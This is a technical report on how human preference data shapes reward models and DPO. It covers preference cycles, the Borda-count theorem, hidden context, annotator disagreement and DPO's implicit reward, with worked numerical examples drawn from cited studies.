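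The selection process combined human checks with AI labels. Its large-scale stage kept comparisons that the best scalar model already predicted confidently, without relabeling them. Any scalar model must fail to predict at least one comparison in a cycle, so this filter would tend to keep the comparisons that scores can fit and send the others back for relabeling. That would remove mistakes, but it could also remove real cycles.

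High benchmark scores can't show which of the two happened, because cycles have little effect on accuracy. In the equal three-way cycle, the best possible ranking predicts 56% of individual votes, while a model that predicts the majority choice for each pair gets 67% right. If one triple in ten were like this and the rest contained no cycle, the scalar model would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy overall. A developer could reasonably ignore that loss, but an overseer could not use the benchmark to find out which prompts have no majority winner.

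Yu and colleagues tested the cleaning strategy more directly, though on AI judges rather than reward models. Within each cyclic group, they ranked the responses by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which removed about 20% of the training data. Training judges on the rest reduced the share of responses in cyclic groups from 64.28% to 50.50%, while discarding 20% of the data at random had little effect. But agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge has learned what people want.

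Another defense of scalars comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. It concerns data without cycles, where scores still don't always follow the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three explanations A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But B wins 140 of its 200 votes, including all 100 against C, while A wins 120 of 200. Bradley-Terry training therefore gives B the highest score and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

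Dong and colleagues summarize a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) showing that this failure disappears when a single annotator labels each pair. With one label per pair and no cycles, the top response wins all its comparisons, the next loses only to the top one, and so on, so ranking by wins matches every label. The condition is realistic, since most reward datasets have one label per pair, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores agree with the majority. In the example, the one annotator who compares A with B has a 40% chance of preferring B, and the scores would then follow a label that most people reject. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), whom Dong and colleagues also cite, show that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make scores agree with majority preferences. Neither approach helps when the majority preferences form a cycle, since no ranking can then match them all.

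### Whether cycles carry a signal

Chawla and colleagues argue that many cycles result from mixing several coherent orderings, and so are neither errors nor evidence of incoherent preferences. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording of the questions and presented each pair in both orders.

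Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ranking plus noise could explain the answers. If each item has one score and independent noise disturbs each choice, then preferences cannot weaken along a chain. For example, a judge who picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. They measured how far the answers fell short of this rule and compared the shortfall with that in data simulated from a single ranking. For every model and task, the shortfall was too large for a single ranking plus noise to explain, even when they held the wording and order fixed.

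They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Each k is a separate ordering with its own scores θ. For each comparison, the model selects ordering k with probability πₖ. It then picks between the two options at random with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows that ordering's scores. Three equally likely orderings are enough to produce Condorcet's cycle. When Chawla and colleagues held out some pairs and predicted them from the others, the mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

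The clearest result concerns people. Chawla and colleagues applied the same model to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, does nearly the reverse, protecting doctors, executives and others who are law-abiding and of high status. The remaining 15% resembles neither. An overseer with only the pooled ranking would miss the large minority whose priorities are almost opposite to it. (Why people disagree in this way is a separate question from whether their votes form a cycle.)

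Ordering cities by population is a factual task with only one correct answer, yet four of the seven models gave answers that took several orderings to explain. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings, which together had 41% of the weight, placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ordering placed Denver 41st. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city. These orderings are internally consistent and predict the model's answers, but they are persistent mistakes. Separating a cycle into coherent orderings therefore doesn't show that any of them should influence training.

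The mixture also leaves some intransitivity unexplained. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the fitted mixture was effectively a single ordering, although the earlier test had ruled out a single ordering with independent noise. These models may weigh different features in different pairs, or their noise may affect several items at once. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish such correlated noise from multiple orderings, and that they have no independent check on the orderings they found. An overseer could use the method to identify which groups of judgments conflict, but would need evidence from outside the votes, such as census figures or annotators' stated reasons, to decide whether a conflict reflects different values or a mistake.

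## Preferences that depend on context

The same two responses can get different votes depending on who judges them, what instructions the judges follow, which other responses are available, and how and when the judges are asked. A reward model whose only inputs are a prompt and a response does not account for these factors.

### Facts the model never sees

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. In the paper's main example, a company trains an AI assistant to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users would rather see something else because they come from richer families. The reward model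 isn't given users' incomes, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out for everyone.

Suppose 80% of users mildly prefer a response without the grant information, while 20% badly need that information. Each cell gives the value (utility) of a response to a user in that group.

| Users | Share | Information included | Information omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't need the grant | 80% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
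| Need the grant | 20% | 5 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.72 | 0.80 |

On average, including the information is worth more than twice as much as leaving it out. But each vote counts the same however much the voter cares, so the response without the information wins 80% of comparisons. As with the earlier 80% majority, Bradley-Terry training gives that response a reward ln 4 higher, and a policy trained with β = 0.1 would almost never mention the grant.

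A model of pairwise preference doesn't solve this problem. It would correctly give an 80% chance that a random user prefers the response without the information. It would also give 80% if the low-income students cared as little as everyone else, valuing a response with the information at 1.0 and one without it at 0.9. In that case, leaving it out would be better on average, by 0.98 to 0.92. Including the information is worthwhile only if the students who want it gain more than 0.4 each, and the votes contain no evidence of how much they gain.

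The annotators' instructions can also be hidden context. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons that annotators judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. The model trained on harmlessness labels did so for only 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. A model trained on both kinds of label did so for 25.1%.

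The experiment probably overstates the problem in the original dataset. Most harmlessness prompts there were attempts to provoke bad behavior, so a reward model could predict the instruction from the prompt. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction.

An overseer can fix this kind of hidden context cheaply, because the developer knows which instruction each annotator received and can give it to the reward model. Income is harder, since someone would have to ask for it, and would first have to suspect that it matters. (Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores, which can show that something is missing without identifying it.)

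### The Borda theorem

With only two responses, the reward simply follows the majority. For larger sets, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score from a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the alternatives. For K responses to a prompt x,

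BC(y) = (1/K) Σ P(y ≻ y′ | x)

where the sum runs over all K responses and y counts as beating itself half the time. The theorem states that r(x,y) > r(x,y′) exactly when BC(y) > BC(y′).

The proof uses the fact that when the training loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, apart from a small correction for regularization. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of responses, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score. This extends the earlier point about win totals to a whole population of annotators with hidden context. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

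Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way, under mild conditions, if hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every response's utility. Some annotators' moods or momentary tastes might add this kind of variation. The Pell Grant case is different because the same fact about a student makes one response more valuable and the other less.

The two rankings can disagree even when, in every pair, most people prefer the response with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks B first, because B wins 65% of its comparisons (40% against A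 and 90% against C) while A wins 60%.

Borda count scores a response by how many alternatives each person prefers it to, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. Extreme needs therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to win can vote against B, its closest rival, even against responses they like less.

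### What more votes cannot settle

A better algorithm can't recover average utility from the same votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In both, response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so A is better on average. Votes split evenly in both populations. An algorithm given only the votes must return the same ranking for both, so it is wrong about at least one, however many votes it has. In general, no method that turns comparisons into a single utility function can always recover the order of average utilities.

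Unlike these imaginary people, real people with mild preferences sometimes change their choice. If one person compares the same two responses many times, the share of votes for each carries information about the strength of the preference, provided the Bradley-Terry model describes that person. Pooling anonymous votes destroys this information. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that the impossibility holds for any continuous model of how preference strength affects choice, as long as there are at least two types of user.

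In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much utility can be lost this way. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person choosing between responses worth 0 and 1 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person contributes one comparison, then for any method there is some population in which the best policy provides about 2.5 times as much average utility as the policy the method finds. Nash learning from human feedback, a method based on pairwise preferences, never does worse than this limit. RLHF can do much worse, especially when the developer compares some pairs of responses more often than others. So a pairwise method can remove some of the worst-case loss, but not the part that comes from the votes.

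Preference strength is also missing when there is only one person to please. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved response in both cases, so Bradley-Terry training treats the two improvements as equally important. This matters when training improves some responses at the expense of others. In a DPO run they tracked, 27 of 100 validation examples had a higher loss than at the start.

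Their remedy is to ask labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected over 25,000 such judgments, and labelers reported that each comparison took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, so the amounts contain information that the choices don't. But the labelers didn't actually pay, and people who know that larger amounts count for more have a reason to exaggerate. The method also rescales each labeler's amounts to the same spread. This stops richer labelers from dominating, but it also hides whether one person cares more than another overall, which an overseer in the Pell Grant case might want to know.

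A less demanding step is to record which judgments came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that linking pairs of judgments is enough to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and they use the estimate to approximately correct DPO's loss. Training DPO to find the best policy exactly requires a label from every type of user on every pair. Even with those labels, they prove that if there are more than three types, any loss of this kind must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

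### Which responses are on offer

Adding a third response to the dataset can change how a reward model ranks the first two, even if nobody changes their mind about those two. In the earlier example, 60 annotators ranked three explanations A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A, and B got the highest score. Without C, A gets the higher score because annotators prefer it to B by 60 to 40. Yet C doesn't help in choosing between A and B. Every annotator places it directly below B, so it could be a slightly worse copy of B.

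A pairwise model is better suited to this case, because it can give A a 60% chance of beating B whether or not C is in the data. DPO has the same weakness as a scalar reward model. Shirali and colleagues prove that its implicit rewards also follow Borda count, weighted by how often each alternative appears in the dataset. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data doesn't help. Those two are almost tied, so most rankings should stay the same after such a small change.

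To see how often the problem might arise, they estimated how much different groups valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated the Borda ranking under different ways of sampling the answers. At least one way of sampling changed the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The same dependence could easily arise in post-training, although these are survey answers rather than language-model responses. Developers usually sample responses from the policy, so a new version of the policy changes which responses are compared, even if the annotators and their tastes stay the same.

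Asking annotators to choose from a longer list creates another problem, because the usual extension of Bradley-Terry assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that adding an option doesn't change the odds of choosing one existing option over another. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the flaw with three guesses at someone's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people love dogs and half love cats, "dog" should get half the votes with or without "feline" on the list. A model that scores all three words equally predicts that the share for "dog" will fall to a third when "feline" is added.

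Including similar answers in a list can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer informative answers and 40% prefer concise ones, and each annotator picks one answer from a list of two equally informative answers and one concise answer. The informative answers split their supporters and get 30% each, while the concise one gets 40%. Training on these choices puts the concise answer ahead of each informative one by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, although 60% of annotators would reject it in a direct comparison.

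Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 also played the annotators, who chose informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training question offered one concise answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%. They say the flaw isn't pronounced with ordinary pairs, and suggest that converting choices from lists into pairs might help. Converting them wouldn't help in the example above if developers only paired the chosen answer with each rejected one, because the concise answer would still beat each informative one by 40 to 30. Asking for a full ranking would help, because 60% of annotators would then place both informative answers above the concise one.

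Near-duplicate responses can also distort rewards trained on ordinary pairs. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who gave different weights to food, art and romance. At first, descriptions focused on romance got the highest average reward, but after the team added near-copies of some descriptions, those focused on art did. They propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so that near-copies share one response's influence. With these weights, the average rewards barely changed when the near-copies were added. The authors say they don't know how common near-duplicates are in practice.

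If the developer recorded which responses were compared, an overseer can check for this kind of dependence without new labels by merging near-duplicates, changing the mix of responses and retraining the reward model. If the top response changes, its score partly reflects the developer's sampling, and the overseer shouldn't treat it as the response people want most.

### How and when someone asks

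Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often don't have the preferences this report has so far assumed. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. They argue that some labels are "non-attitudes" from people who have no opinion but have to answer. Others reflect preferences that people form on the spot from whatever stands out, or result from a confusing task.

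The most striking example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Ratings also change with wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing. In 16.7% of cases where the same person rated two equivalent requests, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

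Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that these inconsistencies don't cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This is weaker evidence for filtering than it appears, because someone who rates everything 100 will look perfectly consistent, so a filter could select strict annotators rather than careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce better reward models.

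*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tests this with pairwise choices. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and one response in each pair drew on personal memories. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to be sure of that difference, and some of the 24 changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

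A rate of 68% is compatible with real preferences, even though it sounds low. If everyone picks their preferred response 80% of the time, a person's two answers to the same pair will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The same rate would result if people were certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. If everyone in the first case leaned the same way, their votes would split 80 to 20 and the reward gap would be ln 4, as in the Pell Grant example, so only repeat answers would tell the two situations apart.

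People seem to be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a delay and with the order reversed. Out of 24 repeats, 16 to 19 matched the original rating exactly, depending on the kind of similarity, and none differed by more than one point.

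Individual choices can be unstable even when their average is stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about where to place advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and found a reliability of about 0.97 between them. This is good evidence against the worry that preference data is mostly random, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. If a question's wording pushes everyone the same way, both halves will contain the same error, so the Pell Grant votes would also pass this test.

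The repeat answers and the option to abstain described earlier would help an overseer here too, especially if some repeats reword the question. If answers change with the wording, the developer needs to fix the question, because more votes would only measure the same bias more precisely. But repetition can't catch every problem with the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers, even if the developer meant something else. To discover this, someone has to ask annotators how they understood the instructions.

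## Disagreement among annotators

An overseer who knows only that 60% of annotators prefer one response to another doesn't know why they are divided, or who disagrees with whom, about what and how strongly.

### Four reasons for a divided vote

Annotators comparing two explanations of opportunity cost might disagree for any of these reasons:

- An honest tie: the responses give nearly the same definition in different words, so people who have to choose pick at random.
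- A split between groups: some people want a vivid example and others a precise definition, and they would all vote the same way tomorrow.
- An ambiguous prompt: "Explain opportunity cost in economics" doesn't say who is asking. Annotators who imagine a schoolchild prefer the concert example, while those who imagine an economics student prefer the textbook definition. They might all agree if the prompt named the reader.
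- A mistake: one response wrongly defines opportunity cost as the value of everything given up, rather than of the best alternative, and some annotators don't notice.

The tie and the split call for the same responses as populations (a) and (b). A developer should correct the mistake, and the model should ask what the user meant by the ambiguous prompt.

A 60% preference for response y can come from two different kinds of population. In one, everyone is unsure and picks y 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of people always pick y and 40% never do. Two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time in both populations (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In both, a scalar reward model scores y ln 1.5 above the alternative, and a model of pairwise preference gives y a probability of 0.6, so neither method distinguishes the populations. Asking the same people again would, because 48% of the first population would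 contradict themselves and nobody in the second would.

It's also possible that 20% of people firmly prefer y and the other 80% don't care and toss a coin. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a 60% vote for y is compatible with any share of indifferent people up to 80%.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had previously included only combined labels. Four people judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs of responses, and could declare a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The team treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

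A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Disagreement rates like these could come from mistakes rather than from people wanting different things. If four annotators each picked the worse response by accident 12% of the time, at least one would disagree with the others on 40% of pairs. The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories for what people might have disagreed about. Three team members then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (Cohen's kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

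| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

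Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several sources of disagreement. In one underspecified prompt, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described how robust and scalable the server was, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The second conclusion is less secure than the first. Researchers assigned the categories by reading the responses, and the list has no category for inattention. Because two responses nearly always differ in length or format, a disagreement caused by inattention could be attributed to one of those differences.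 And where a response contains an error, one side may be wrong rather than expressing a different preference.

MultiPref also lets researchers study who disagrees with whom, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. This doesn't by itself show that experts have different standards, because the groups would oppose each other on about 9% of such pairs even if all four people shared one standard and each picked the better response 82% of the time.

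Averages can hide such disagreements. Jha ranked six language models using each group's labels and got the same order both times. With ten models, the same shifts in win rates would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking. As with cycles, a stable ranking of models gives little reassurance about a reward model's training data.

### How scalar models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained scalar reward models on each dataset and measured the score gaps on 500 held-out pairs. The gaps were similar whether annotators agreed on a winner or were divided, even when the team trained the models on every individual label rather than on combined labels. Ideally, the gaps would be larger when annotators agreed.

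One of these models predicted HelpSteer2's combined scores directly. Its average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. On diverging pairs the gap was 1.22, about halfway between the two. But it rose to 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences in both directions, where an overseer would most want a warning. (In a separate test, gap size was slightly worse than chance at identifying such pairs.)

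Training on every label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident about pairs that annotators agreed on, as well as pairs that divided them. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. Even a 67% prediction would multiply the odds of the favored response by more than a thousand in a policy trained with β = 0.1. A larger public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 84% on agreed winners and 76% on agreed ties, so it strongly favored one response even when most annotators saw no difference.

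Scalar models don't have to behave this way. If a pair had enough votes and the model trained on all of them, two responses that divided people evenly would get the same score. The more likely problem is that the model has to predict from the text alone whether a new pair will divide people, and it may have learned mostly what people like on average, such as longer answers. A model of pairwise preference trained on the same votes could make the same mistake.

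Even with a perfect fit, the overseer couldn't tell whether people were divided or indifferent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that training on the share of votes instead of the majority label only turns disagreement into a smaller score gap.

### Labels that reveal a split

The three-population test shows which extra data would distinguish population (a), where all annotators are indifferent among the three explanations, from population (b), where half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A.

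| What the developer collects | (a) Indifferent | (b) Split |
|---|---|---|
| Many anonymous votes on A and B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| The same person's vote on A and B, twice | Half contradict themselves | Nobody does |
| The same person's votes on A–C and C–B | Half of those who pick A over C also pick C over B | All of them do |
| Votes with a tie option | Ties | No ties |
| Strength of preference | "Slightly better" at most | "Much better" in both directions |
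| One favorite among A, B and C | A third each | Half A, half B, nobody C |
| Written reasons | No consistent reason | Vividness or precision |

More anonymous votes can't distinguish (a) from (b), but everything else in the table can if people answer honestly. Saravanan and colleagues give general guarantees for telling such cases apart. Under these guarantees, a developer who wants to be 95% sure about this one pair would need roughly 600 repeat answers and 2,500 anonymous votes to measure persistent disagreement, but fewer than 40 votes with a tie option to measure indifference. These figures cover the worst case. For populations as clear-cut as (a) and (b), asking ten people twice would usually be enough, because ten people answering by coin toss have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all repeating their first answers.

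People don't always use a tie option. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena are most common between closely matched models, but the median rate was only 21.1%. Closely matched models can give very different responses, so some of the remaining votes may reflect real preferences. Developers have little reason to discard the ties they get. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu et al., 2025) found that including some tied pairs improved reward models. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted DPO to use ties without harming performance on translation and summarization.

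Asking people to choose a favorite from three responses can reveal a mix of tastes even if the votes are anonymous and each person votes only once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, so every pairwise vote is 50–50, whatever the responses are and however many people vote. It shows that choices among three can identify the mix, provided that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and the responses vary enough. In population (b), the clue is that nobody picks C, the compromise. Favorites split into equal thirds in (c), the cycle, as in (a), but pairwise votes distinguish the two because (c) has two-to-one majorities. As the "cat" and "feline" example showed, a developer shouldn't feed choices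 from lists straight into an ordinary scalar model.

Annotator identities are useful because a person's votes on different prompts can partly replace repeat answers. Someone who prefers the concert example to the textbook definition may prefer examples elsewhere too. Detecting such patterns takes many labels per person. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators' individual ways of labeling and explaining were hard to detect on single items but stable across many. The study had only four annotators per dataset, with hundreds of labels each. MultiPref's annotators labeled about 225 examples each on average, and HelpSteer2's about 75. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people in five countries gave their personal opinions, with a median of 67 comparisons each.

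Many datasets lack the information needed to study disagreement among annotators. Jha couldn't compare groups of annotators in PRISM because only one person rated each conversation. HelpSteer2 now includes individual scores, but not the identities of the people who gave them. When a dataset does identify its annotators, an overseer also has to check which items each person labeled. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who labeled only 184 of 1,677 items and whose missing labels looked like disagreement.

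Written reasons are the most direct way to tell a difference in taste from a mistake or an ambiguous prompt. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. At first, their answers were identical on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified answers that differed but were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different interpretations of the comment. Reviews like this are slow, but a developer could limit them to pairs on which annotators have strong opposing preferences.

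### Reward models that track annotators

Annotator-level models use annotators' identities in different ways, and some remove the disagreement an overseer would want to see. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts for differences in how raters use a 0–100 scale, pulling each rater's adjustment toward the group average. Without these adjustments, a reward model fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual annotator.

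In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that every pair has one underlying true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Their method estimates that preference from the votes, estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their votes match it, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It then trains the policy with less weight on pairs where reliable annotators disagree. With DPO on MultiPref, this raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%.

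The assumption of one true preference becomes a problem when tastes differ. If 60% of annotators always prefer concise answers and 40% always prefer detailed ones, then with enough labels the method would treat the majority's choice as the truth and rate the minority as almost completely unreliable. The weighted vote would then look nearly unanimous, and a benchmark win rate wouldn't reveal that the minority's preferences had been discounted.

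Results on HelpSteer2 suggest that some of the gains come from giving less weight to contested pairs rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable. The dataset does not identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead. About 1,000 people worked on the dataset, so "annotator 1" is many people, yet most results still improved.

Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm uses annotators' identities to sort them into types by their votes, then trains a policy for each type. It can combine these policies into one that limits how much worse any type does than under its own ideal policy. A developer who wants one model for everyone can therefore still find out which types it serves poorly.

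### When one label is enough

A developer may still have good reasons to use majority labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that whether it does depends on the annotators' role. Some annotators apply the developer's own policy to cases the developer has no time to judge. Their disagreements are noise, and the developer can overrule them. For example, a company that wants one policy on dangerous requests has no reason to give each user the safety rules they would vote for.

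Other annotators provide evidence about facts, and voting reduces error in these cases. If each annotator independently spots the more accurate response 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But Coyne argues that if annotators are evidence of what a community thinks, the developer wants to know the split itself. Annotators might also have the authority to decide on the public's behalf. Majority rule could then be a fair way to settle disagreements, but only if the annotators are a random or representative sample of the public.

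Majority voting works less well on matters of taste. If people are split 60 to 40, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will side with the minority 35% of the time, so similar prompts will get contradictory labels. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and deciding what role annotators should play in each. A developer could then take a majority vote on accuracy while keeping the full split of votes on style.

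Identity data also carries a privacy risk. A developer needs only a random code for each annotator, but dozens of votes about politics, religion or health under one code can reveal a lot about that person. The risk is greater in datasets like Community Alignment, which guided people to talk to the model about their values. One compromise is to keep the codes private and publish the vote on each pair, along with how often people contradicted themselves. Outsiders could then tell (a) from (b) without tracking any individual, but they couldn't check whether the same people were outvoted every time.

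## Estimating preferences without a scalar reward

Some training methods that developers call reward-free still assume that every response has a score. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) identifies two approximations behind RLHF. The first is that scores for individual responses can replace pairwise preferences, and the second is that a reward model trained on collected responses will also be accurate on the new responses a policy writes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the second approximation by removing the reward model, but it still makes the first. A method can represent preference cycles only if it gives up the scores too.

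### The score inside DPO

In ordinary RLHF, the best policy π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, run this formula backwards to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. If Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

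Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))

DPO adjusts the policy's own probabilities to fit the comparisons, with the same logistic loss that a reward model uses. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward.

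In the earlier example of an 80% majority, training with β = 0.1 raised the odds of y over y′ from even to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. An auditor can recover the vote from the two models' probabilities. Multiplying the logarithm of those odds by 0.1 gives ln 4, and σ(ln 4) is 80%.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this formula can express any scalar reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. They describe DPO as fitting a reparametrized Bradley-Terry model. Like other scalar reward models, DPO therefore can't represent cyclic preferences.

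Removing the separate reward model gives auditors one clear advantage, because the implicit reward describes the model people will use. After ordinary RLHF, an auditor must check the reward model and then find out how closely the policy followed it. After DPO, anyone who knows β and has access to the trained and reference models' probabilities can score any response, including one they wrote.

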